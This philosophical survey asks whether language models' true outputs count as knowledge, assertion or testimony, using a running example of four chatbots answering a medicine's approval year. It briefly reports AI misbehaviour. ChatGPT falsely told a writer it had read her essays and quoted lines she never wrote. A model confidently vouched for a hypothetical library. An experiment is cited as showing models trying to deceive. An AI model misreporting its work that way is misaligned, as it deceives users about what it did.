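# Whether true outputs of language models count as knowledge, assertion or testimony

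## What is being asked, and the ideas it rests on

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Many of the sentences these programs produce are true, and people read them to find things out. When a person tells a friend the date of a battle, the friend usually assumes that the speaker believes the date, means what the words mean and will defend the claim if someone objects. It is unclear whether any of this holds for a program. Philosophers have therefore asked whether a model's true outputs count as knowledge, assertion or testimony. An output here is a declarative sentence that the model produces, taken as true or false. An assertion is a speech act that puts a claim forward as true, and testimony is telling that can give a hearer knowledge on the source's word.

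Suppose regulators approved a medicine in 1998, and four people each ask a different chatbot what year that was. Each person reads the same true sentence, "The medicine won approval in 1998."

The first chatbot's answer comes from recall. Hundreds of documents in the model's training text give the approval year as 1998, and training has left the model strongly disposed to complete such a sentence with that year. The second chatbot's answer is a guess. Its model's training text contained almost nothing about this medicine, so the model produced a year typical of similar medicines, which happened to be right. The third chatbot ran a search, found the regulator's page and copied the year from it. The fourth found no document with the year in it, but it found that the medicine's ten years of market protection, which began on approval, ended in 2008. The model subtracted ten, and a short program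 repeated the subtraction and confirmed the result before the chatbot answered.

Unless the chatbot shows a link or its working, a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether it is a guess or comes from the regulator's page, though most people would want to treat the two very differently.

### How a model produces the sentence

A language model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes its basic operation as computing P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. After "To be or not to", for example, "be" might get the highest probability. The system adds a likely token, feeds the longer text back into the network and repeats the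 step until the answer is complete. A mechanism called attention lets the network use other tokens when it encodes each one, so it can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

The weights come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers run the network over a collection of websites, books and articles, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the network's predictions. Nobody enters the medicine's approval year in a table of facts. If the year appears in many documents, the adjustments lead the network to give 1998 a high probability in the right place. If the medicine hardly appears at all, the network may spread its probability over several plausible years. It still outputs one of them, so a guess can produce the same sentence as recall.

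Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on chosen examples of prompts and good responses, and after that on responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also use automatic feedback, in which a program tests whether code runs or a calculation is correct, and training reinforces the responses that pass. Both kinds of feedback can change how a model responds when it has little information. If raters prefer a confidently stated year to "I don't know", the model will tend to give a year.

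Retrieval and tools work mainly by changing the network's input. In retrieval, surrounding software runs a search and adds the text of a page to the input, so the prediction of the next token depends on the regulator's page as well as on the weights. To use a tool, the model writes a command, such as a line of code for the subtraction. Other software executes the command and adds the result to the text that the model continues.

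Millière and Buckner would call it a redescription fallacy to conclude that talk of knowledge is pointless because all four answers are only predicted tokens. This reasoning leaves out the later training, which fits the model for purposes beyond prediction, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner are equally wary of inferring real competence from a right answer. The test question may have appeared in the model's training text, or the model may rely on a superficial regularity, and it may then fail when an experimenter rewords the question.

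Calling an output true also assumes that it means something. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from text cannot connect words to the world, and so cannot produce meaningful sentences. Millière and Buckner survey several replies that start from the idea that names refer through chains of use leading back to the things named. A model that takes its words from human writing may inherit those chains. If so, its output "The medicine won approval in 1998" can be true as a sentence of English, but whether the model knows or asserts it remains open.

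### Three separate questions

Does the model know that the medicine won approval in 1998? Is its output an assertion, testimony or something else? Does the hearer, the person who reads the output and believes it, come to know the year? The first question is about the state of the model, the second about the status of the sentence, and the third about the reader's belief. These questions are easy to confuse. A common example is the argument "It doesn't know anything, so you can't learn anything from it", which draws a conclusion about the reader from a claim about the model.

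Even among human beings, knowledge, assertion and testimony do not always occur together. People know many things they never assert, and liars assert things they do not believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, an actor who says on stage "I'm in the biology department" does not invite the audience to believe that he works there.

A hearer can also come to know something the speaker does not know, or fail to know something the speaker does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two such cases from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In the first, Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, has read the textbooks on evolution and faithfully teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she does not believe it. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know this from Stella even though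 she does not know it herself. In the second, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin knows that he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn so. Quinn's belief is true and comes from a good source, but he would have held it despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying. On Lackey's view, Quinn therefore does not know that Kevin is moving.

Many combinations are possible with models, too. One could hold that in the recall case the model has a belief-like state, meaning an internal state that functions in some ways as a belief does, and that this state is good enough for knowledge. One could still deny that the output is an assertion, because the model makes no commitment by producing it. One could also hold that the model neither knows nor asserts anything, but that the reader still learns the year, much as one learns the temperature from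 a thermometer. Even if the guess is an assertion, it does not follow that anyone gains knowledge from it.

Philosophers' answers vary most on the status of the sentence a model produces. Some think nobody asserts it, while others attribute the assertion to the model, to someone else such as the company that runs the chatbot, or to a character in a kind of fiction. Still others compare the sentence to an instrument reading or think it needs its own category.

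According to the survey article *Testimonial knowledge*, a person has distinctively testimonial knowledge only if their belief is based on the testimony, not merely caused by it. If a caller croaks "I have a cold" and the listener believes it because of the croak, the belief is based on a symptom rather than on what the caller said. Similarly, if a reader follows the third chatbot's link and believes the answer is 1998 because the regulator's page gives that year, the chatbot's output led her to the page, but her belief is based on the regulator's word.

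### What knowledge requires

Discussions of knowledge usually start from the definition that a person S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. "Justified" here means that S's belief has adequate support, whether or not S has ever defended it to anyone. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

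Critics of the belief condition have an example much like that of the approval year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes Colin Radford's 1966 case of Albert, who answers a quiz question about Queen Elizabeth's death with "1603". Albert thinks he is guessing, but he also gets most of the other questions right, because he once learned these dates and never forgot them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Opponents reply either that Albert tacitly believes it or that he is too unsure to know it. Either way, Albert's answer has a different source from a real guesser's, though a listener could not tell this from his confidence or wording.

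There may also be a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want to count the right answers. People who say that a chatbot "knows" a date may mean something equally weak. The philosophical dispute is about the stronger sense.

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier 1963) showed that the three conditions are not enough for that stronger sense. Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to whatever the person knowingly deduces from a justified belief. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, because the president of the company told him so, and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, because Smith counted them ten minutes ago. Smith deduces that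 the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and he believes it. But unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are his own and he based the belief on a count of Jones's.

Stories like this are now called Gettier cases, though they are much older than Gettier. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who runs towards a mirage and finds water there under a rock. Language models supply new cases. Smith reasons through a falsehood, but forbidding that would not rule out every Gettier case. For example, a man in a park sees a perfect robot dog and believes that there is a dog in the field. There is one, hidden from him a few feet away. He has arguably inferred nothing from anything false, yet he is right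 only by luck. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that extra conditions of this kind will always fail if a belief can satisfy them and still be false, because the story can then be altered so that the belief comes out true by accident.

Three later ideas matter most for language models. Reliabilists either replace justification with a reliable process or explain it in terms of one. On their view, S knows that p if p is true and S's belief comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Fred Dretske thought it a merit that this approach makes it easier to credit animals with knowledge. On virtue accounts, of which Ernest Sosa's is the best known, knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's skill. One gust of wind may blow an archer's well-aimed arrow off course and another may blow it back to the target. The shot is skilful and it hits, but it does not hit because of the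 skill. Defenders of a safety condition hold that a person knows something only if their belief, formed in the same way, could not easily have been false.

The phrase "in the same way" matters for beliefs about dates. The medicine was approved in 1998, and that would still be true in any situation much like the actual one, so a guess of 1998 could hardly have been false. But the same guessing could easily have produced 1997. A safety condition that considers only the belief in 1998 is therefore satisfied by the guess, which is surely the wrong result. Duncan Pritchard's suggestion that knowledge is incompatible with too much risk of forming a false belief does better, because it also covers the other years the guess might have produced.

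### Assertion and testimony

A sentence is not yet an assertion. Someone who remarks that if it is raining there will be umbrella sellers in the street has uttered the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. Philosophers explain in at least five ways what turns an utterance into a claim:

- To assert is to express a belief or, to allow for lies, to give the hearer reason to think that one has it.
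- To assert is to speak with the intention that the hearer believe the claim, and do so partly because she recognises that intention.
- To assert is to commit oneself to the truth of the claim, for instance by becoming liable to defend it or take it back when someone challenges it.
- To assert is to perform an act that is subject to a particular norm. Timothy Williamson's candidate is that one must assert only what one knows.
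- To assert is to produce an utterance of a kind whose function is to give hearers true beliefs, where this function explains why people go on making and accepting such utterances.

Marsili's *The definition of assertion* treats the commitment view as influential, but supporters of the view still have to explain what being committed amounts to. On the norm account, an utterance that breaks the norm is still an assertion, but a faulty one. A person who guesses the approval year and states it flatly has asserted something he should not have. Other philosophers replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief in the norm, and so draw the line between proper and improper assertions elsewhere.

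Which of the five accounts one adopts determines what to look for in the case of a language model. Under the first two, one looks for beliefs and intentions. Under the commitment view, one looks for someone or something that can be obliged to defend or retract a claim. Under a functional account, one looks at the history of the practice, and this approach may require less of the individual speaker.

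Testimony is also hard to define. Some philosophers identify it with assertion. C. A. J. Coady required more, including that the speaker have the competence or authority to state the matter truly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey distinguished two kinds of testimony. Speaker testimony is an act of communication by which someone reasonably intends to convey information, and hearer testimony is an act of communication that a hearer reasonably takes to convey information. Hearer testimony seems able to include what chatbots produce, but it still requires an act of communication, and it is debatable whether a model performs any.

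According to the transmission account, testimony gives a hearer knowledge by passing on what the speaker already knows, so a speaker who doesn't know something can't pass on knowledge of it. Greco, in *The Transmission of Knowledge*, compares this to distributing goods as opposed to producing them. A doctor who tells a patient that his results are negative passes on her knowledge. A used-car salesman who says that a car has never been in an accident does not, even if he knows it is true, because the customer still needs some evidence of his honesty. Greco concludes that transmission covers only part of what people learn by being told things.

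The assurance account, roughly as Nickel describes it, holds that a hearer can come to know something because the speaker, in telling her, assures her that it is so. Critics object with the example of an eavesdropper. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows just as much about the friend as you do, overhears. Only you have received an assurance, but Evelyn seems to have no less reason to believe that the shop is open.

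On the reliability account, whether a hearer is justified in believing a statement depends on whether the processes behind it, and perhaps also the hearer's own checks, tend to yield truths. David Barnett objected in 2015 with a case of two informants. Rebecca, who is reliable, reports heavy traffic on one road, and Umar, who is unreliable, reports that another is clear. For all the hearer can tell, the two are equally reliable. Barnett argued that it would therefore be strange if she were justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. The people who received the recalled year and the guessed year are in much the same position, except that the two sentences they received are identical.

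## The view that the text is nobody's word

On one view, none of the four chatbots told anyone when the medicine won approval. The sentence each put on the screen may be accurate, but no one said it, so the reader has no one's word for it. Philosophers who defend this view mostly name something that assertion or testimony requires and then argue that a language model lacks it. They disagree about whether the missing requirement is an intention to communicate, a concern for the truth, respect for the hearer or a mind that the hearer can question, so a reply that defeats one of their arguments may not defeat the others.

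### Intention and meaning

On the most radical version of this view, the outputs mean nothing. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

The case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a bat, the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally think she is talking about that. Most people would still judge that what she said is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helped to settle which kind of bat the sentence was about, though her listeners had good reason to choose the other kind. They then argue more generally that marks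 and sounds mean nothing in themselves and that people could interpret them in endlessly many ways. Conventions narrow the choice, but a speaker must still adopt one set of conventions. For example, someone who says that there is something in the boot may be following the British convention and mean the back of a car, not a piece of footwear. None of this has to be conscious. Sita counts as intending to talk about the animal simply because a thought about the animal explains her words.

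Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. Software divides text into tokens by how often strings of characters occur, not by what they mean, and gives "bat" the same numerical code in both senses. Training then adjusts the network to predict tokens, and engineers can train the same kind of network on images or brain scans instead. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if such a system intends anything, it intends to predict the next token. When Sita tells someone which subway train to take, she consults her beliefs about the subway, whereas the model's output is based only on statistics about tokens.

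Part of this argument is weak, because a model need not lose the distinction between two senses of a word. A token starts with the same code everywhere, but attention then changes how the network encodes it based on the words before it, so "bat" after "cricket" and "bat" after "cave" produce different internal states. Whether either state is a thought about bats is a separate question.

The main reply rejects the first premise. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, separates what a speaker means from what words mean in a public language. A person who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks"), aware only that it is a noun followed by a verb. He may then say something true without knowing what he has said. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this minimal use of language a phatic act. Green thinks that models perform phatic acts, because they are highly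 sensitive to grammar, and that their words therefore carry their usual meanings. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of the same letters forms no words, because grammar played no part in how it got there. Some words are ambiguous, such as the name "Aristotle", which may refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate. The rest of the text will often settle which one it refers to, and where it does not, the model is in no worse a position than people who are ambiguous without noticing.

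Hattiangadi and Schoubye would class a model's text with a trail left in the sand by an ant that happens to look like an English sentence. They also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on its texts would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, which they take to show that the outputs do not depend on whether anyone can understand them. But a photocopier would also produce the same page in either community, and they accept that a photocopy means what its original means. Their better point is that a photocopier preserves an author's text, whereas a model composes new sentences. Still, a model's sentence resembles English because of how people use English, and not by accident as the ant's trail does. That seems enough for the words to have meaning, if not for a speaker to mean something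 by them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people can learn from a chatbot's outputs even if the outputs are meaningless. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader in effect pretends that a competent English speaker wrote this, and gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an ersatz meaning. Only one sense of "bat" makes the answer relevant and true, so she chooses it and forms a true belief about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that such beliefs can be knowledge but not testimonial knowledge, and they leave open how the knowledge arises. The natural explanation is that the chatbot's strings are regularly true when people read them as English. "True output" would then be shorthand for a string that is true on the reading people give it.

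### Understanding other minds

One could agree with Green about what the words mean and still deny that the model performs a speech act with them. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, accepts that when a model outputs "It is raining", the sentence means that it is raining. He takes no stand on whether models have intentions in general, but claims that they cannot have intentions about what other people think, and that assertion requires such an intention.

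The argument starts from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Church records from Murcia, Spain, show that between 1600 and 1836 the daily chance of rain was 71% higher when the church had held prayers for it within the past month. Economists who studied the records do not think the prayers caused the rain. Drought led people to pray, and in that region the conditions that made a drought also tended to bring rain afterwards. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is the probability of rain when one observes prayer, and P(rain | do(prayer)) is the probability when someone makes people pray. The first can be higher than P(rain) even if the second is not. Since the same correlations could appear whether or not prayer causes rain, nobody can work out the causes from correlations alone.

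According to Tiehen, language models learn only correlations, so they do not understand causes. Understanding minds means having a causal theory of how beliefs and desires combine to produce actions, so models do not understand minds either. On the account of assertion that derives from Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson, a speaker must intend to be believed and must also intend the hearer to recognise that intention. A system with no concept of belief or intention cannot intend the hearer to do this.

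One objection is that models do well on tests of understanding other minds. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Winnie Street and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions involving six layers of mental states (I know that you believe that I want, and so on), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that the word "pain" is observable, unlike other people's pains, so a model can learn which words tend to go with it without inferring a hidden cause. He adds that a system that understood minds would constantly use that understanding to bargain, plead, lie and threaten for its own ends, and he finds little evidence that models do this.

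Neither part of the case is secure. Pearl's limit applies to a learner that only observes. When developers train a model on whether its own code runs, the model learns from the effects of its actions, which are much closer to Pearl's interventions than to church records. This undermines the argument that models cannot understand causes, though it does not show that they do. As for behaviour, Tiehen concedes that regular lying or blackmail by models would count against him far more than test scores do. He mentions a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues that, taken at face value, shows models trying to deceive people. He also admits that his argument may not work against accounts on which a speaker can assert something by expressing a belief, without having thoughts about the hearer's mind.

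### Concern for the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for the speech of someone who does not care whether what he says is true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. In a passage that Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt points out that bullshit need not be false. The bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A salesman who makes up a figure for a phone's battery life may happen to give the right one, but he has still hidden from the customer that he was not trying to get it right.

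In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) applied the idea to chatbots. They objected to calling false outputs "hallucinations", as many people did. They argued that these programs cannot be concerned with truth, and that their designers built them to produce text that merely looks like an attempt to state it. In the recording *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries explains that soft bullshit is anything produced without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive people about the nature of the enterprise. Calling an output soft bullshit therefore doesn't require supposing that the model has intentions. The second chatbot's lucky guess at the approval year would count as soft bullshit, even though it is true.

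But indifference to the truth would not stop the guess from being an assertion. People who bullshit usually assert things, and the norm account counts even a flatly stated guess as an assertion. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) accuses language models of bullshit but still describes their outputs as assertions. To conclude from indifference that the text is nobody's word, one must also assume that only someone who cares about the truth can give their word. That is doubtful, since people hold careless speakers to what they say.

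DeVilling suggests that the indifference might come from training. Raters tend to prefer fluent and complete answers to hedged ones, so training favours whatever gives an impression of reliability. The result is "bullshit without bullshitter". In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks for code that uses a hypothetical library called FastJSON, and the model supplies some and adds that the library is significantly faster than the standard one. Accurate internal probabilities would not solve this problem. Suppose a model gives fifty answers, each with an internal confidence of 70%, and thirty-five are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", the reader has no way to know that fifteen are wrong.

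DeVilling offers illustrations rather than new measurements, and overstates the case by writing that truth has no influence on the reward. Raters can mark down answers they recognise as false, and automatic feedback selects for accuracy wherever a program can check the answer, which is more often possible for subtraction than for the approval dates of obscure medicines. DeVilling proposes going further and rewarding models for admitting uncertainty and for claiming no more than the evidence supports. If that would work, indifference to truth comes from one way of training language models and is not inherent in them.

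Hicks and colleagues could reply that selecting a model for accuracy does not make it care about accuracy, just as a clockmaker who rejects every clock that loses time does not make the remaining clocks care about anything. This is right, but someone who wants to know the time only needs the clock to be accurate for some stable reason, and the clockmaker's tests provide one. A lack of concern for accuracy is a fault in a person whose honesty one depends on. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* makes a related point when it objects that Frankfurt's project was a moral one and that the charge against ChatGPT misunderstands both his philosophy and the technology.

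### Respect for the hearer

Perhaps what matters is a speaker's attitude to the person she is talking to. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from a challenge by Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller. If an airport employee's announcement over a loudspeaker is an assertion, why not the same announcement from a computer, when it has the same function and passengers learn from it in the same way? Almotahari denies that they learn from it in the same way. The argument, slightly condensed, is this:

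1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the hearer.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. To make assertions, one must be able to pass on knowledge as people do when an assertion succeeds in every way.
4. Only someone able to speak cooperatively can pass on knowledge like that.
5. So present language models cannot make assertions.

A speaker with discursive respect is disposed to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to speak accordingly. Usually this means trying to get things right for that person. Almotahari treats conversation as a joint project, a little like a contract, in which each side owes the other a fair contribution. If I ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help, then walk off as he begins to answer because I was "just curious", I have let him down.

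The case for the second premise depends on this reciprocity. If a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. Someone who walks away from a person in mid-sentence owes them an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is responding owes it nothing. Almotahari therefore argues that the model had no such respect. Even a milder substitute for respect would create the same obligation if it played the same part in conversation. Almotahari suggests that respect is owed only to beings that disrespect can harm, for example by making them feel small.

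The example of the closed tab may show only that models cannot be slighted, which leaves open whether they can be disposed to serve a hearer's purposes. A reader can stop reading a friend's letter mid-sentence without being rude, even though the friend wrote it with consideration for her. Walking away from a conversation is rude partly because the other person is there, and nobody is there when a reader puts down a letter or closes a tab.

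Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a deliberately narrow sense, for speech that passes on knowledge through cooperation. Very young children do not make assertions in this sense either, though they can pass on knowledge in other ways, and models may too. Almotahari compares models to reliable clocks and, perhaps more aptly, to macaques, whose signals can inform others without anyone giving their word. A hearer who cares only whether the text is true could accept the whole argument and keep using the chatbot, but she could no longer believe the text on the grounds that someone was trying to get things right for her.

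In the last part of the paper, Almotahari returns to meaning. Someone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true knows how to let that guide her assertions, just as someone who understands what winning is in chess knows how to let it guide her moves. If this kind of guidance requires discursive respect, models may not understand what it is for a sentence to be true. Almotahari presents this as a challenge and does not claim that it is unanswerable. The challenge succeeds only if the argument about the closed tab does.

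### A mind to question

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT (2025) objects to the practice of posting a model's text as if a person had written it. TsviBT argues that even when two people publish identical texts, how each came to write it matters a great deal, because it affects how a reader should take the text and what she can do next. She may want to ask what the writer meant, what the writer considered and rejected, and how sure the writer is. She may also want to track how often the writer has been right, which is possible only if writers stake their reputation on what they say.

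She may also want to trace a claim to its origin. Suppose David decides that a group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has one witness, not two. A model's text tends to hide such chains because it summarizes what people say without naming them. TsviBT writes that, as of 2025, a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

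The example of the two chatbots, one of which recalled the approval year while the other guessed it, supports TsviBT's claim that origins matter even when texts are identical. A reader who knew how each chatbot had arrived at its sentence would trust one and not the other. But the example does not show that the origin has to be a mind, because the reader would want to know whether the process keeps the output in line with the facts, and she can ask that of a process that involves no thought.

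One of the essay's readers made the point with two imaginary posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an unproved claim in arithmetic. Anyone can easily check the number. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' own accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If a model turned out to have produced both, the number would still disprove the conjecture, but the stories would be worthless. The approval year falls in between. A reader who follows the third chatbot's link to the regulator's page only has to trust the regulator, while a reader with no link has to rely on the chatbot.

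Other readers objected that models do investigate, and that GPT-5 had searched for information, written code and corrected itself when given a hard enough task. TsviBT replied that what matters is investigation that leads to new concepts. That is a very demanding requirement for testimony about a date. Users can also question a chatbot. In one of DeVilling's examples, a model states the time in Tokyo, then withdraws the claim when the user asks whether it is sure, explaining that it has no access to the time. The more serious difficulty is that a chatbot's answers to questions come from the same kind of process as its first answer, so a chatbot that guessed the year may also make up a source for it. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn also hold that speakers can make assertions only if they are exposed to sanctions, and it is not obvious that a model has anything to lose if it is wrong.

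Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, build a general theory on the absence of a mind in language models. They describe a model's answer as a walk through a network of tokens, in which each step is likely given the steps before it and nothing marks the difference between a true continuation and a false one. They find seven "fault lines" between this process and human judgment. People draw on perception, while models have only text (grounding); people make sense of situations, while models split strings (parsing); and people remember events, while models store associations (experience). People also have goals (motivation), reason about causes (causality), notice when they are unsure (metacognition) and have something at stake (value), and Quattrociocchi and colleagues think none of this is true of models.

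Some of the contrasts Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw between models and people are too sharp. They write that models may fail to keep track of beliefs and intentions where young children succeed, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's scores on the questions about six layers of mental states. They treat a model's "I'm not sure" as mere wording, though researchers have looked for belief-like states inside models. They also suggest that, unless something outside the model constrains it, an output is grounded in fact only when the probabilities happen to coincide with the facts. In the recall case, the probabilities match the facts for a reason. The model gives 1998 a high probability because many documents state that year, and the documents state it because regulators approved the medicine in 1998.

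They worry mainly about readers. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that a person has an answer without having done the work of judging it. They hold that this persists even when the answers are accurate. But people who ask a doctor or open an encyclopedia also get an answer without doing that work, and this is a large part of what testimony is for. It is acceptable because someone else has done the work. With three of the four chatbots, somebody or something did at least part of it. The people who wrote the training documents gave the year, the regulator published it, and a program repeated the subtraction. The fourth chatbot guessed, and nobody checked anything.

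## The view that the model itself asserts

Someone who asks a chatbot when the medicine was approved will probably say afterwards that it told her the year. People often say that chatbots answer, suggest, apologise and change their minds, usually without intending a philosophical claim. Some philosophers think these descriptions are literally true. If they are, all four chatbots asserted that the medicine was approved in 1998, including the one that guessed.

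### From answering to asserting

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with human beings. On this view it makes assertions, asks questions and gives commands, and its words reflect what it knows, believes and wants. Their first premise is a set of simple observations. When people ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells them that it is Paris, and when they correct it about who wrote a book, it acknowledges the mistake. Their second premise is that having some mental features implies having others. Whatever answers questions performs speech acts, speech acts are actions, and whatever acts has intentions and therefore goals. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic also knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it. Anyone who grants that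 ChatGPT answered the question about France therefore has good reason to grant the rest.

Cappelen and Dever offer these links as evidence, not definitions. A witness who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand has good reason to think he is the murderer, though he might not be. Similarly, imagining a machine that gives all the right answers but understands nothing shows only that right answers could mislead people. To defeat the argument, a sceptic must find something that assertion requires and show that chatbots lack it. Pointing to their mistakes is not enough, because children also make things up and refuse to defend what they say, and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

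The philosopher Peter Graham examined this reasoning in "Did Claude Tell You That?", a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). He finds in it both a prima facie case, which is enough to create a presumption, and an argument. The case for assertion rests almost entirely on the presumption, because answering a question is already a speech act, and telling someone that Paris is the capital of France is already asserting it. A reader who accepts the observations as Cappelen and Dever word them doesn't need the network to conclude that the chatbot asserts. The dispute is over whether she observes a chatbot telling her something, or only a sentence that answers her question when she reads it as English.

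Cappelen and Dever reply that people are excellent at detecting minds and speech. Hardly anyone thinks that a pavement has opinions or that a neighbour has none, and Cappelen and Dever would put the success rate well over 99%. A great many people have dealt with chatbots at length and judge that these systems say things, which Cappelen and Dever take as strong evidence that they do. But people achieved that success rate in a world where almost everything that spoke fluently was human. They may be responding to fluent speech, in which case they would misjudge the first fluent thing without a mind. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this worry, that people detect minds only by recognising other people, and answer that audiences attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. However, an author who writes about a talking cloud has already settled that the cloud thinks,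 so the audience doesn't have to detect a mind.

The evidence from earlier chatbots is mixed. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, used simple pattern-matching to turn what people typed into a psychotherapist's questions. Cappelen and Dever mention a vice-president who took it for a person but lost patience after four sentences, and they stress that everyone now recognises ELIZA has no mind. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) recall Weizenbaum's report that users who played along felt they were talking with someone sympathetic.

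Stone and Stojnić also describe a more recent conversation, which the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it would judge the essays by reading them, and when she sent a link it called the piece "stunning". When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. One of Cappelen and Dever's observations is that ChatGPT will read over a user's work and suggest improvements, and for a while Guinzburg seemed to be observing this.

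ChatGPT may still have asserted something in her case, since a person who falsely claimed to have read the essays would have been lying, and people lie by asserting. But its words led an attentive user to misdescribe what it was doing, which is a good reason not to let users' descriptions settle whether chatbots assert. Stone and Stojnić hold that chatbots' sentences have their ordinary meanings, since otherwise they could not be false. They think even a system without beliefs or intentions can produce sentences with such meanings. One can therefore agree with users that the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true when a chatbot produces it, and still doubt that the chatbot told them so.

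Cappelen and Dever think it is hard to grant that a chatbot answers questions while denying that it knows the answers. They imagine Adam, who takes this position after Anthropic's chatbot Claude answers his question about Spain. They object that his position leaves unexplained why Claude keeps getting such questions right. But the training text can explain this, just as it explains the recalled approval year. Yunlong Cao went further at the UC Irvine conference. Cao argued that experts can in principle verify any algorithm by examining its steps, so the algorithm itself best explains a computer's output and mental explanations are unnecessary. That seems too strong, since a complete list of the multiplications would show that a network computed "1998" without explaining why the network tends to be right about medicines. The training documents and the regulators' decisions behind them explain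 that, and this explanation does not obviously need beliefs or intentions either.

### What people ascribe to machines

Cappelen and Dever's case depends partly on the judgments people make when they deal with machines, which psychologists can test. Kneer (2021) compared judgments about a human being and a robot in a preregistered experiment. It measured separately whether participants thought the agent lied, whether they thought it intended to deceive and did deceive, and how much they blamed it. Participants can make one of these judgments without the others. On most accounts a liar has to assert something, so a participant who calls a robot's statement a lie seems to have granted that the robot asserted it, even if she thinks it silly to blame a robot.

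*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared three types of agent, including artificial ones, and varied what the agent knew and how things turned out. The type of agent affected how much participants blamed it (F = 9.77, p < .001), but the effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation that the study's other factors left unexplained. The type of agent had no detectable effect on how wrong participants thought the action was (p = .76) or on how far they attributed knowledge to the agent (p = .10). Attributions of knowledge depended mainly on the agent's epistemic state in the story, which accounted for 57% of the variation, measured the same way. A p-value of .10 does not establish that participants treated machines and people alike, but the results suggest that they attributed knowledge mainly on the basis of the information the agent had, and that the type of agent mattered more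 when they assigned blame.

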